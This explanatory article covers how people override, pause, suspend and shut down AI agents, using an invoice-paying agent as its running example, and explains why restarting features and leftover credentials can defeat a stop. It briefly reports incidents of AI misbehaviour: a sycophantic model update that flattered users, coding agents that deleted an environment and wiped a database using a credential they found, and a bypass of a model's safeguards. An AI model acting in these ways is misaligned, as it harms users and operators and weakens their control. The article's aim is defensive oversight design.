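# Stopping an AI System That Behaves Unsafely: Human Override, Shutdown and What an Off Switch Proves

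## What it means to stop an AI system

Stopping an AI system means that a person halts or limits it while it is running. The person might reverse a single decision or shut the system down entirely. Much of the vocabulary comes from factories, where engineers have spent decades working out how to stop dangerous machines, but it only partly fits AI systems. A press or a conveyor belt stands in one place and usually has one owner, while the parts of an AI system often belong to several organisations. Much of an AI system's work also consists of instructions to other computers, which stay in force after the system halts.

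Concern about whether people can stop machines in time predates today's AI systems. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned of machines "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it", because they work faster than people can gather the information they need to step in. He gave the example of a bottle factory set to maximum output, whose unsaleable stock bankrupts the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

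### The parts of a system

Imagine a company that uses an AI system to pay its bills. The system reads each invoice, matches it to an order and pays it. It pays two invoices a minute, averaging £500 each, which comes to £1,000 a minute or £60,000 an hour. No employee approves the individual payments.

A system like this is an agent: it carries out tasks of several steps by using tools such as accounts, files and outside services. Agents differ in how much they do alone. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) describes a range from tools that only suggest an action and wait for a person's approval to systems that run continuously unless a human overrides them. The invoice agent sits near the far end. A system's place on the range depends mostly on what its owner gives it access to. The Gulf News opinion piece *AI's kill switch* distinguishes software that checks an invoice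 from software with authority to pay it, even if both use the same model to read the invoice.

When most people say "AI", they mean the model, which takes in text and puts out text and does nothing else by itself. Ordinary software, the surrounding program, feeds the model its input and turns its output into actions. For example, when an invoice arrives, the surrounding program passes the text to the model with a list of available tools: the company's ledger, an email account and the bank's payment service. The model might then output a request to pay a certain firm £480 from the main account. No money moves until the surrounding program reads the request, checks it against any limits the company has set, and sends an instruction to the bank. The program needs a credential, such as a password or digital key, to use the account. It then passes the bank's reply to the model, and the next step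 begins.

This division of labour shows where an AI system can be stopped. Perez observes that a model's output becomes an action only through the program that runs it, and that this program is conventional software, which someone can halt by revoking the credential, closing the account or cutting the connection, whatever the model writes next. The argument is sound provided that the agent cannot obtain a second credential or alter the program meant to restrain it, which depends on how the company has built the system.

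The company that pays the invoices is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to work and answers for its use. It rents the model from a supplier, the company that provides the model or the service on which a system runs. The bank is neither deployer nor supplier, but the agent could not do its job without it. Each of the three can halt only some of what happens. The supplier can refuse the company access to the model but cannot call back a payment. The deployer can revoke the credential, but the model will go on serving the supplier's other customers. The bank can freeze the account, but the agent may continue to send emails promising payment.

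Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) note in *AI Kill Switches*, a briefing for policymakers, that whoever has technical control over a shutdown need not be the developer or owner of the technology. Faults can also spread from one component of a system to another. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes agents as connected components that plan, reason and act in sequence, so a faulty component can disrupt every later step. If the invoice agent misreads a bank detail in the first step, the error leads to a wrong payment in the fourth and a false ledger entry in the fifth.

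### The kinds of stop

People use "shut it down" for several quite different actions. The table separates them.

| Action | What it does | Example with the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Override | Replaces or reverses one decision or action while the system goes on running | A clerk rejects a payment of £4,000, enters the correct £400, and the agent continues with the next invoice |
| Pause | Halts the system for a short time and keeps its place in the work | The agent waits for twenty minutes while a clerk telephones a firm to check its new bank details |
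| Suspension | Halts all or part of the system until someone has met a stated condition | The company keeps the agent off until its auditor has explained a run of duplicate payments |
| Shutdown | Ends the system's operation so that it does not resume without a human decision | The company closes the agent down and returns the bills to its accounts staff |
| Withdrawal of permissions | Removes some of what the system's credentials allow | The agent can still read and sort invoices but can no longer release money |
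| Return to an earlier version | Replaces the current model, instructions or program with an older set | An update makes the agent misread tax amounts, and the company goes back to last month's version |

Unlike the other three basic kinds, an override leaves the system running. It suits an isolated mistake. If the fault lies in the agent rather than in the one invoice, an override corrects a single payment while two more go out every minute.

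Pause, suspension and shutdown all halt the work, but they differ in what must happen before it restarts. A pause can end on a timer or a click. A suspension ends when a set condition is met, such as an auditor reporting or a repair passing its test. After a shutdown, nobody need expect the system to return, and restarting it requires a new decision. The boundaries are not sharp in practice. A pause that nobody remembers to end becomes a suspension without a condition, which is a poor state for a payment system because no one is then responsible for repairing or replacing it.

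The last two rows of the table combine the basic kinds. Withdrawing a permission suspends part of a system, which can then keep reading but can't make payments. Returning to an earlier version shuts down one version and starts another. This is attractive because the work continues, but the older version must still exist, and the deployer may have no control over that if the model belongs to a supplier.

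Perez recounts a large-scale suspension in June 2026. On 12 June, the US government ordered the AI developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages and was fully restored on 1 July, after the company had trained a classifier (a filter that screens what goes into or comes out of a model) to block a known way around the models' safeguards. The suspension reached more users than the order targeted because the available control was too coarse, and it also affected deployers who had done nothing wrong. A company whose invoice agent ran on Fable 5 would have lost its model however well the agent was behaving.

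Legislators use slightly different categories. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). To throttle a system is to slow it, for example by cutting the invoice agent from 120 payments an hour to ten. This is easiest to treat as another partial suspension, since it removes most of the agent's capacity and leaves the rest in use.

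### The emergency stop and its three categories

"Kill switch" is the popular name for what engineers call an emergency stop. Feldgoise and colleagues use the term for any mechanism that lets an organisation rapidly shut down a process it believes is contributing to a harmful event, and they trace the practice to refineries and chemical plants. The governing standard for machinery is ISO 13850, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its 2006 edition defines the emergency stop as a function, set off by "a single human action", that averts or reduces hazards to people, machinery or work in progress. According to the ANSI Blog, published by the American standards body, the 2015 edition also requires that the function be available at all times and that the machine not run again after an emergency stop until a person resets it.

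So the emergency stop is quick to use, always ready and slow to undo. For what the machine does in the seconds after someone presses the button, engineers use another standard, IEC 60204-1, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It distinguishes three categories of stop, which manufacturers' documents describe in plain terms.

- **Category 0** removes power at once. Schneider Electric, which makes electrical equipment, calls this an uncontrolled stop, since the machine has no power left with which to brake or steer.
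- **Category 1** brings the machine to a halt under control, with the power still on, and cuts the power when the machine has stopped.
- **Category 2** also halts the machine under control but leaves the power on afterwards. In the manual for its robot arms, Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, the manufacturer specifies that the arm keeps to its planned path while it comes to rest.

The fastest stop is probably the safest for a saw blade close to a hand, but on other machines an abrupt stop can cause harm. Perez describes how the Washington transit authority used a "glide stop" for ordinary escalator halts, which slowed the steps to rest within 60 inches, because the abrupt emergency stop could throw riders off their feet. In a chemical plant, a sudden halt may itself cause an accident, because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material in check, and cutting the power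 can release them. The choice of stop category therefore depends on an assessment of the particular machine, with one restriction. The sensor maker wenglor's *Stop Category* states that category 2 is for changes of operating mode and must not be relied on for a shutdown in the event of danger.

IEC 60204-1 covers the electrical equipment of machines, not language models, so applying it to an agent is an analogy, but a useful one if access takes the place of power. A category 0 stop of the invoice agent would revoke its bank credential and end the surrounding program at the same time. No further payments would leave, but the agent may have paid an invoice without recording it, and whoever takes over may pay it again. In a category 1 stop, the agent takes no new invoices, finishes or cancels the current one, updates the ledger, and then loses its credential. At one invoice every thirty seconds,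 this means perhaps another half a minute of operation and another £500 paid out. A category 2 stop leaves the agent idle with its credential still valid, which is convenient for a short pause. If the agent has been paying the wrong people, wenglor's restriction applies well here too, because a system suspected of misusing its access should not keep it.

People disagree about how well the idea of a switch fits AI. Hall (2026), in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, asked several specialists about this. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley, contrasted a factory, which has one big switch, with AI, where the switch is "more of an aspiration than a reality". Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, found the metaphor reductive for so many interconnected technologies. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation thought a local cutoff was probably trivial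 to make ("You literally unplug a cable") and a worldwide one close to impossible.

These answers conflict less than they seem to, because they concern systems of different sizes. The Indian Express (2026) explains that a large AI service has no single plug, because its computing is spread over many data centres with backup systems designed to keep it running. This is a serious obstacle for a government that wants to halt every copy of a model. The company with the invoice agent only needs to halt its own agent. It can leave the data centres running and revoke the agent's key to the bank account, provided it knows which keys the agent holds.

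### The safe state

In a Category 1 stop, the power goes off only after the machine has reached what engineers call a safe state, in which losing power will hurt nobody. For an AI system, a safe state is one in which the halted system, and whatever it was controlling, does no further harm. European law uses the same phrase in its requirement that providers of high-risk AI systems build in a means of interruption.

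The designers of a process plant work out its safe state beforehand. Perez describes the usual arrangement, in which a sensor reading that crosses a set threshold triggers automatic controls, which move the valves in a fixed order until the plant is at rest. In a common design, a loss of power also moves the plant towards that state. An AI agent has no safe state unless someone has designed one, and when it is stopped, it leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent.

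An instruction of the second sort is an in-flight action, which another system has already received when someone orders the stop. The Gulf News piece, which also uses the example of a payment agent, notes that halting the agent may not cancel a payment instruction that has gone to another system. The business has to find out whether the payment is pending or complete, and whether anyone can still prevent it. If the bank takes ten minutes to process each instruction, the invoice agent has twenty payments in flight at any moment, worth about £10,000, and even a perfectly executed shutdown stops none of them.

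Reaching a safe state is often harder than halting the agent. For the invoice agent, a safe state would require at least that no new payment can leave the account, that the company knows what happened to each instruction already sent, and that the ledger agrees with the bank. Even this is safe only for a while, since unpaid firms begin to charge interest or withhold deliveries. In the meantime, people, fixed rules or another system must do the agent's work. This substitute is called the fallback. A takeover occurs when a task passes from the AI system to a person who can continue it.

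A company that relies on such an agent has three questions to answer, preferably in advance. Would it be stopping the agent because the supplier's service has failed, or because the agent is running and doing harm? What would the person in charge need in order to halt the agent and still get the bills paid? If that person can switch the agent off at any time, how much does this prove about the agent's safety?

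## Supplier failure and unsafe behaviour as two different reasons to stop

A company may stop using its invoice agent because the agent can no longer work, or because it is working and doing damage. In both cases, the accounts department is likely to hear that something is wrong with the AI. The company has to find out which problem it has, because the measures that keep a service running through an outage can also keep a misbehaving agent running.

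### What each term covers

A supplier failure leaves a system unavailable or degraded (still responding, but slowly or only some of the time) because its supplier, or something the supplier depends on, has failed. The failure may be technical, such as a fire in a data centre, but a supplier can also go bankrupt, withdraw a product or lose the legal right to offer it.

A running system behaves unsafely when its actions cause or threaten harm, or exceed what its deployer has authorised. For example, an agent behaves unsafely if it pays the wrong firm, or if it pays the right firm from an account it was not authorised to use, even if nobody loses money.

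A practical test is whether switching the agent off would reduce the harm. It would if the agent is behaving unsafely, since every further minute of its work adds to the harm, but not in a supplier failure, where the harm comes from work that nobody is doing. Suppose each problem lasts three hours and, at two invoices a minute, affects 360 invoices worth about £180,000. After an outage, the company pays them late, perhaps with interest. If the agent has been sending the money to the wrong accounts, the company has to recover £180,000 from strangers.

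Many supplier failures are partial, so the agent may keep working intermittently and still need to be stopped. If the model answers only one request in three, the agent may leave payments unrecorded, which creates the same risk of paying twice as an abrupt stop. The company therefore suspends the agent so that only one party is paying bills at a time, and shuts it down if the supplier has gone for good.

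| | Supplier failure | Unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| What has gone wrong | The supplier, or something it depends on, no longer delivers the service properly | The system does harm, threatens to, or exceeds what its deployer has authorised |
| How it shows itself | Errors, delays or silence, usually within minutes | Wrong results from a system that looks healthy, sometimes weeks later |
| Whether the company can trust the system's own reports | Mostly: they may have gaps, but the outage gives no reason to doubt what they contain | No: the fault behind the wrong action may also have corrupted the record of it |
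| Who can end the problem | The supplier; the deployer can only work around it | Usually the deployer, by withdrawing access, though a fault in a rented model needs the supplier to repair it |
| What the fallback must provide | Enough capacity to do the work | Enough capacity, by a method that does not share the fault |
| What the company must preserve | The queue and the status of every unfinished task | The same, plus the evidence: inputs, outputs, instructions, permissions and model version |
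| What permits a restart | The service works again and the company has settled its unfinished tasks | Someone has found and corrected the cause, and a person with the authority to do so has approved the restart |

Supplier failure and unsafe behaviour probably differ most in how easy they are to detect. Anyone can see that a service has stopped responding. The *AI lending trap*, an opinion piece on bank lending in the Hindustan Times, argues that the most dangerous credit model is one that keeps confidently approving and rejecting borrowers after the conditions that made it reliable have changed. Borrowers take months to default, so the lender may have issued many bad loans before the losses show that the model has weakened. The piece recommends watching for several weak signals together, such as odd movements in approval rates and growing disagreement between the model and experienced underwriters.

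Indusface's *An AI Kill Switch Is Only Half the Control* claims that many organisations track whether an application is up, but far fewer track whether its answers are getting worse. The article gives no figures, and Indusface sells web security products, but the claim is plausible. Software can check every minute whether a service is responding, while checking its answers requires someone who knows what they should have been.

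The agent's own reports are also unreliable after unsafe behaviour, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. If it misreads a bank detail, it sends the money to the wrong account and makes a false entry in the ledger. During an outage, the accounts staff can start from the ledger and fill in the gaps, but after unsafe behaviour they have to start from the bank's records and check the ledger against them.

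Stopping an unsafe system causes an outage, which needs a fallback plan just as much as a supplier failure does. But the fallback can't be a second copy of the same system, which would be the most convenient replacement if the supplier had failed. Indusface gives the example of a bank that uses a model to flag suspicious transactions. If the model becomes unreliable, switching it off spares honest customers from being blocked but also removes a working defence against fraud, so the bank needs an earlier model, fixed rules or human reviewers ready to take over.

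### How resilience features can revive a stopped system

Engineers expect computer services to fail, so they build in features that restore service without waiting for a person. These features are valuable when a supplier fails, but they can also return a system to service after it has been stopped for unsafe behaviour.

| Feature | During an outage | After a stop for unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
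| Retry | The surrounding program sends a failed request again after a short wait | The company revokes the bank credential, the program keeps trying, and payments resume when someone renews the credential for another purpose |
| Automatic restart | A supervising program starts the agent again after a crash | A clerk ends the agent's program, and the supervising program starts it again within seconds |
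| Spare copy | A second copy of the agent takes over when the first goes silent | A clerk halts one copy, and the other carries on through the queue with the same instructions |
| Failover | Requests go to another data centre or supplier when the usual one does not answer | The company blocks the model, and a different model receives the same requests and the same permissions |

These features are working as designed when this happens. Each one reacts when an agent stops responding or returns an error, and an agent that a clerk has halted stops responding just as a crashed one does. For example, Kubernetes, a widely used program for running software across many machines, starts a replacement whenever fewer copies are running than the operator has specified. If someone ends the only copy of the invoice agent, a new one will usually be running soon afterwards. To keep the agent off, the operator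 has to set the number of copies to zero, which takes a different command that an accounts clerk is unlikely to know.

The remedy is to record the stop outside the agent and make every restarting feature check that record before starting anything. The manual reset of a factory emergency stop works in a similar way, but for an agent the rule has to cover its spare copies and its second supplier as well as the program the clerk halted.

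Applying this rule to every interruption would cause needless stops, which halt a system that should have kept running. If a ten-second network fault on a Friday evening also required a manual reset, for example, the bills would go unpaid until Monday. Without any such rule, the company risks a missed stop, in which a system that should be off keeps running. The record therefore has to include the reason for each interruption, so that ordinary faults can clear automatically while a stop that a person ordered for cause stays in force until a person lifts it.

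When nobody yet knows the reason, the sensible default depends on which mistake would do more harm. A late payment does less harm than a misdirected one, so the company should keep the invoice agent off while it finds out. A bank with no other defence against fraud might reasonably keep a doubtful screening model running for another hour while it calls in reviewers.

An outage can also cause unsafe behaviour. Suppose the agent sends a payment, the bank carries it out, and the connection fails before the bank's confirmation arrives. The surrounding program treats the request as failed and sends it again, so the firm receives its £500 twice. Payment services commonly prevent this by attaching a unique number to each instruction and ignoring repeats. If the company's program creates a new number for every attempt, a short network fault can produce hundreds of duplicate payments, and the accounts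 staff have to deal with the outage and the unsafe behaviour at the same time.

Many organisations seem poorly prepared for a stop of either kind. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reports a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast. A vendor's survey should be read with some caution, and the 79% may include organisations that have a shutdown method but haven't tested it. Still, a company that has never tried to shut its agent down is unlikely to know which of its resilience features would restart it.

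### Rules for continuity and rules for stopping

Regulators generally treat the two problems in separate provisions. The clearest example is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). GOVERN 6.2 calls for contingency processes for failures or incidents in high-risk data or AI systems that come from third parties. MANAGE 2.4 calls for ways to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or results don't match its intended use, and for people who know that this is their responsibility. A company could satisfy either provision and neglect the other. For example, a contract with a second supplier would help with GOVERN 6.2, but it wouldn't give anyone the means or the duty to switch the system off, as MANAGE 2.4 requires.

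The EU's AI Act also separates supplier failure from unsafe behaviour, though less neatly. Article 15(4) requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and suggests achieving this through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. Article 14(4)(e) requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure (European Commission, *Article 14*).

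Article 15(4) offers only weak protection against supplier failure. It concerns the robustness of the system as built and mentions backup plans as an option, so a provider could comply with it and still leave its customers with nothing to fall back on if it went bankrupt. Neither this provision nor the one on the stop button settles what should happen when redundancy and stopping the system conflict. The designer of a system with automatic failover has to work out how to satisfy both.

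The Reserve Bank of India's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), released as a draft on 24 June, contains both requirements in separate chapters. It applies to banks, other lenders and credit information companies. Paragraph 43 requires them to plan for a model that becomes unavailable, performs worse or fails, with fallbacks such as manual work, a substitute or a backup. Paragraph 60 requires them to have ways to override, suspend or deactivate AI models, "including kill-switch arrangements". The draft also requires contracts for third-party models to include continuity and exit arrangements, and it makes the bank answerable for a model's results, whoever built it.

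The central bank issued the final guidance on 3 December 2026, with additional safeguards for AI models that can use tools and act on their own (Kumari, 2026, *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards*). Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility* reports that the final text still expects institutions to be able to override or shut down models through kill switches, but sets no uniform standard or deadline for them. Mint lists business continuity among the requirements of the June draft, but neither report covers what became of it in the final version. The final text is therefore looser than the draft, and a bank that wants detailed instructions for stopping a model because of supplier failure or unsafe behaviour will have to write most of them itself.

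The lower rows of the comparison table have the least support across the wider body of rules. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements on stopping in only seven. None gave a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume.

### A security order that reached customers as an outage

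The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 is hard to classify, because a government ordered a stop for security reasons but customers experienced a supplier failure.

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. On Thursday night, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had found a way round the safeguards. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. The written order came at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

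The two sides gave very different accounts of why this was necessary. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries of concern would use the models, according to a copy of the letter cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials also complained about the company's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that a senior official made a similar complaint and that a source close to Anthropic denied its executives had been hard to reach.

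Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in statute. It also argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt all new releases by leading developers. Reuters reported that export control specialists had raised a legal doubt, since customers use these models remotely and the export rules do not control remote access.

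The technical evidence favours Anthropic, with some reservations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, several less capable models found the same flaws and every model tested could reproduce the one working demonstration of an attack. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research report, though Anthropic had shown her the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking for the restrictions to end. None of this answers the officials' other complaint, that Anthropic had refused their request for a pause.

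Customers saw little of the argument. The software developer Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. It received a reply at 9:57 p.m. Eastern time and an error at 9:59, more than four and a half hours after the written order. The error had the code 404, which web servers return when they cannot find something, and a message that recommended another model, Claude Opus 4.8, and linked to Anthropic's statement. A person could follow the link to learn the reason, but a program that checked only the code could not tell whether the model was unavailable because of a national security order or because its name had been misspelt.

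For the invoice company, this was a supplier failure. The company could not end the problem itself, and moving to Opus 4.8 was a reasonable fallback because the order did not cover that model. Buying backup access to Fable 5 through a second cloud provider would not have helped, because Anthropic withdrew the model on every platform.

A cautious deployer would still have asked why the supplier had stopped. The bypass allowed people to misuse the model for hacking, but it did not affect whether the model had read last week's invoices correctly. If the supplier had withdrawn the model because it misread numbers, the company would have had to check several days of payments as well as deal with the outage. A supplier's withdrawal of a model is therefore always a reason to arrange a fallback, and sometimes a reason to review the model's finished work.

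The service came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fable 5 had been offline for 15 days by 27 June, and called the blackout unprecedented and "deeply jarring" for developers. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on Anthropic's own services on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described this as a fragile truce. Anthropic promised to restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as quickly as possible, so customers who bought the model through those companies had to wait longer even though the controls had been lifted.

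The loss lasted more than eighteen days. If the invoice agent worked eight hours a day and had no fallback, the company would have missed twelve working days and accumulated 11,520 unpaid invoices worth nearly £5.8 million.

The returning model also behaved differently. By Anthropic's own figures, the new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, and blocked requests went to Opus 4.8. This might make no noticeable difference to an accounts agent, but a company that used Fable 5 to maintain software could not assume it was getting back the system it had tested in June. Such a company should repeat its tests before restarting, even though it had experienced the original problem only as an outage.

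### An update that changes behaviour while the service stays up

The reverse happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when the service kept running but the supplier changed how it behaved. On 25 April the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and endorsed their views, including their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI (2025) explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* that the update had done well in its standard tests and in trials with a small share of users, although some expert testers had felt that the model behaved slightly oddly. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

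In this episode, the supplier caused unsafe behaviour. It could be called a supplier failure because the fault arose in the supplier's product and only the supplier could repair it, but almost every other row of the table fits unsafe behaviour. The service answered promptly with no errors, and failover would never have started because nothing was down. A deployer that treated the episode as an outage would have waited for an alarm that was not coming. It is better to ask separately where a fault comes from and what it does.

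The episode mainly affected people using ChatGPT, but the same risk applies to an invoice agent whenever it uses a version of a model that the supplier may replace without notice. Suppose an update makes the model more agreeable. The agent would then be more likely to give in when a firm insists that the agreed price was £4,800, not £480. Each payment would look normal, and the company's monitoring would show a healthy service.

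The Reserve Bank of India's draft covers this in paragraph 53, which directs banks to consider changes in a model's behaviour that result from "provider-driven updates". Another paragraph requires a bank to define what counts as a material change, which then triggers fresh validation and approval. This works only if the bank finds out about the change. The draft's continuity paragraph is less helpful because it groups worse performance with unavailability. A bank needs a fallback in both situations, but a monitor that checks whether the model answers will detect only unavailability.

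A deployer has two partial defences. It can rent a fixed version of the model, if the supplier offers one, and move to a new version only after testing it. It can also run a set of old invoices through the model every morning and check the results against the known correct answers. Fifty invoices would probably reveal a large change, such as misreading tax amounts, but might well miss a subtle shift in tone or agreeableness, as OpenAI's much larger tests did.

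### An agent that causes an outage

An AI system's unsafe behaviour can also cause a supplier failure. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption to an Amazon cloud service the previous December. According to the newspaper, engineers had allowed the agent to make changes, and it had deleted and recreated the environment it was working on.

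Amazon disputed this account. It blamed user error, saying that an employee had misconfigured access controls, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual work. It also said the interruption had affected only one service, which customers use to examine their cloud spending, in one region. Amazon had an interest in defending its product, and the newspaper relied on unnamed sources, so it remains uncertain how the blame should be divided. In both accounts, an AI tool was involved and someone had given the tool or its user too much access.

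For customers who wanted to see their cloud bills, this was a supplier failure, whichever account of the outage is right. They could only wait or work from their own records. Amazon's engineers had to restore the service, but the agent that had supposedly caused the outage was still available for use, so they also had to make sure it couldn't repeat the deletion.

When an organisation suspects that an agent has caused an outage, it should withdraw the agent's access before restoring the service. Engineers normally respond to an outage alarm by restarting whatever has stopped, which may include an agent that worked on the failed service. If the agent returns with the same task and access, it may delete the environment again. If the suspicion proves wrong, the organisation has lost the agent's help for a few hours.

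Nobody has to settle whether user error was to blame before stopping the agent. Withdrawing its access prevents another bad choice if the agent chose badly, and corrects the mistake if an employee gave it excessive permissions. The cause matters later, when someone has to decide what to repair. Amazon said it had introduced further safeguards, including mandatory peer review before anyone gains access to live systems. This review addresses excessive access and would be useful whichever explanation is right, but it wouldn't improve an agent's judgement about when to delete something.

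### Replacing the model and keeping the fault

A deployer that distrusts its model may switch to another supplier. Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio, quoted by ITPro, advises organisations to avoid unnecessary dependence on a single provider and to look for alternative models. This is good advice for a supplier failure, but switching models corrects unsafe behaviour only if the fault lies in the model.

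Suppose the invoice agent has paid £30,000 to a fraudster, who emailed it "new bank details" for a genuine firm. The model may have missed obvious signs of forgery that a better model would catch. Or perhaps the fraudster had broken into the firm's mailbox, and the company's instructions told the agent to accept any change of details from a known address. A new model following those instructions would make the same payment. The agent's permissions may also have been too broad, if it could send any sum to an account it had never paid before. Changing the model would not fix that either, and the next mistake could be just as expensive.

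Even a fault that appears to belong to one model may be shared by several. In Anthropic's tests after the June withdrawal, a rare published example, GPT-5.5 from OpenAI and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI also found the flaws that Fable 5 had found in response to Amazon's prompts. A deployer that objected to this behaviour and replaced Fable 5 with either model would still have had the behaviour after the switch.

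Before the company switches models, its staff can test both while the agent's permission to pay is withdrawn. They can give each model the existing instructions, the fraudulent email and a sample of ordinary invoices, then compare what each proposes to do. They should repeat the test several times, because the same model may give different answers to the same input. If both models propose the fraudulent payment, the instructions are probably at fault, although the models may share a weakness. If only the old model proposes it, the fault is probably in that model. Neither result rules out a problem with the permissions, which staff have to check separately by listing what the credential allows.

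Automatic failover skips this investigation and sends the work to the second model within seconds, with the old instructions and credential. The company wants this after an outage, but after a stop for unsafe behaviour, the second supplier's model should remain off until someone has established which part of the system was at fault. In the meantime, the bills go to the accounts staff.

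## The controls a stop needs and the state it must leave behind

Before the accounts staff can take over the bills again, someone has to stop the invoice agent. That person can intervene at several points, from blocking a single payment to shutting down the data centre that runs the model. Each option leaves something running, and some also stop work unrelated to the agent.

### Where a stop can act

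| Where the stop acts | Who holds the control | How fast it works | What it misses | What else it halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single action | The deployer, through an approval step or a limit in the surrounding program | Before the action takes place, if the approval rule covers it | Every action outside the rule | Nothing, though work may queue for approval |
| The agent's process | The deployer's technical staff, or the platform that hosts the agent | Seconds | Helper agents, scheduled jobs, spare copies and in-flight actions | Other tasks in the same process |
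| Its credentials | The deployer's administrators and the service that accepts the credential | Seconds, or perhaps an hour if the service honours temporary passes | Credentials nobody has listed, and in-flight actions | Every other program that uses the same credential |
| Its network access | The deployer's network staff or cloud provider | Seconds to minutes | In-flight actions, and work on the local machine | Other programs on the same connection, perhaps including the monitoring |
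| The supplier's model service | The deployer for its own key, the supplier for the whole service | Seconds for a key; hours for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 | Actions the model has already requested, and copies of the model that others run | All the deployer's programs on that key, or all the supplier's customers |
| The data centre and its chips | The data centre's operator | Minutes for one machine, much longer for every copy of a model | Copies elsewhere, and everything outside the data centre | Every customer's work on those machines |

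These times are rough, and they assume that the person in charge knows where to go and already has access.

A control on single actions is usually an approval step. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied the public documentation of 30 widely used agents and found that four browser agents asked for approval only at risky steps such as logging in or paying, while three agents for software developers asked before editing files or running commands. The invoice company could require a clerk to approve any payment above £2,000. That would catch a single £4,000 error, but the agent could still make 120 wrong payments of £480 in an hour, worth £57,600 in total.

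By switching an agent off, most people probably mean ending its process (the running copy of its surrounding program). That doesn't necessarily end everything the agent has started. The agent may have set up a helper agent to email firms about missing order numbers, which may run as a separate process. If the agent has scheduled a job, such as a payment run every Friday at five, the operating system or a cloud service will start it on time even if the agent is no longer running.

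Revoking a credential works even if nobody can find the process. The company should revoke it at the service that accepts it, because deleting the agent's copy leaves any other copies usable. But many services exchange a long-lasting key for a temporary pass, then accept the pass until it expires without checking whether the key is still valid. If the bank's passes last an hour, the agent could pay out another £60,000 after the company has revoked its key, unless the bank can cancel the pass too. Short-lived credentials reduce this exposure. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends them in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity".

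The company may also have missed a credential. In *Containing AI agents of chaos*, Vallas describes an agent at PocketOS that found a credential with excessive permissions in an unrelated file and used it to wipe the customer database and the backups in nine seconds. Vallas, who works for a company that promotes physical disconnection, argues that software alone should not protect critical systems. A person would have had no realistic chance of stopping the deletion in nine seconds, so only a limit that was already in place could have helped.

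Cutting network access stops the agent from using even credentials that nobody has listed, provided that it has no other route out. But if the agent's logs travel over the same connection, the company can no longer monitor the agent when it most needs to. Payment instructions may also queue on the local machine and go out as soon as someone restores the connection.

The model service is further from the payments. If the company cancels its key to the model, the surrounding program receives no new decisions, but it may still carry out earlier ones. A single reply from the model could contain ten payment requests, and the program could process all ten after the connection is cut. A supplier's control over its own service also doesn't automatically cover versions of the model that other organisations run independently, as Gulf News points out.

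Controls in the data centre's hardware are newer. IT Brew reports that on 28 September 2026 Nvidia launched Sentry, which is meant to monitor agents at the hardware level and quarantine those that go outside their boundaries. Sentry might matter a great deal to a company that runs thousands of agents. For the invoice company, shutting down a rented machine would be a clumsy way to stop a payment, because the bank can refuse the payment.

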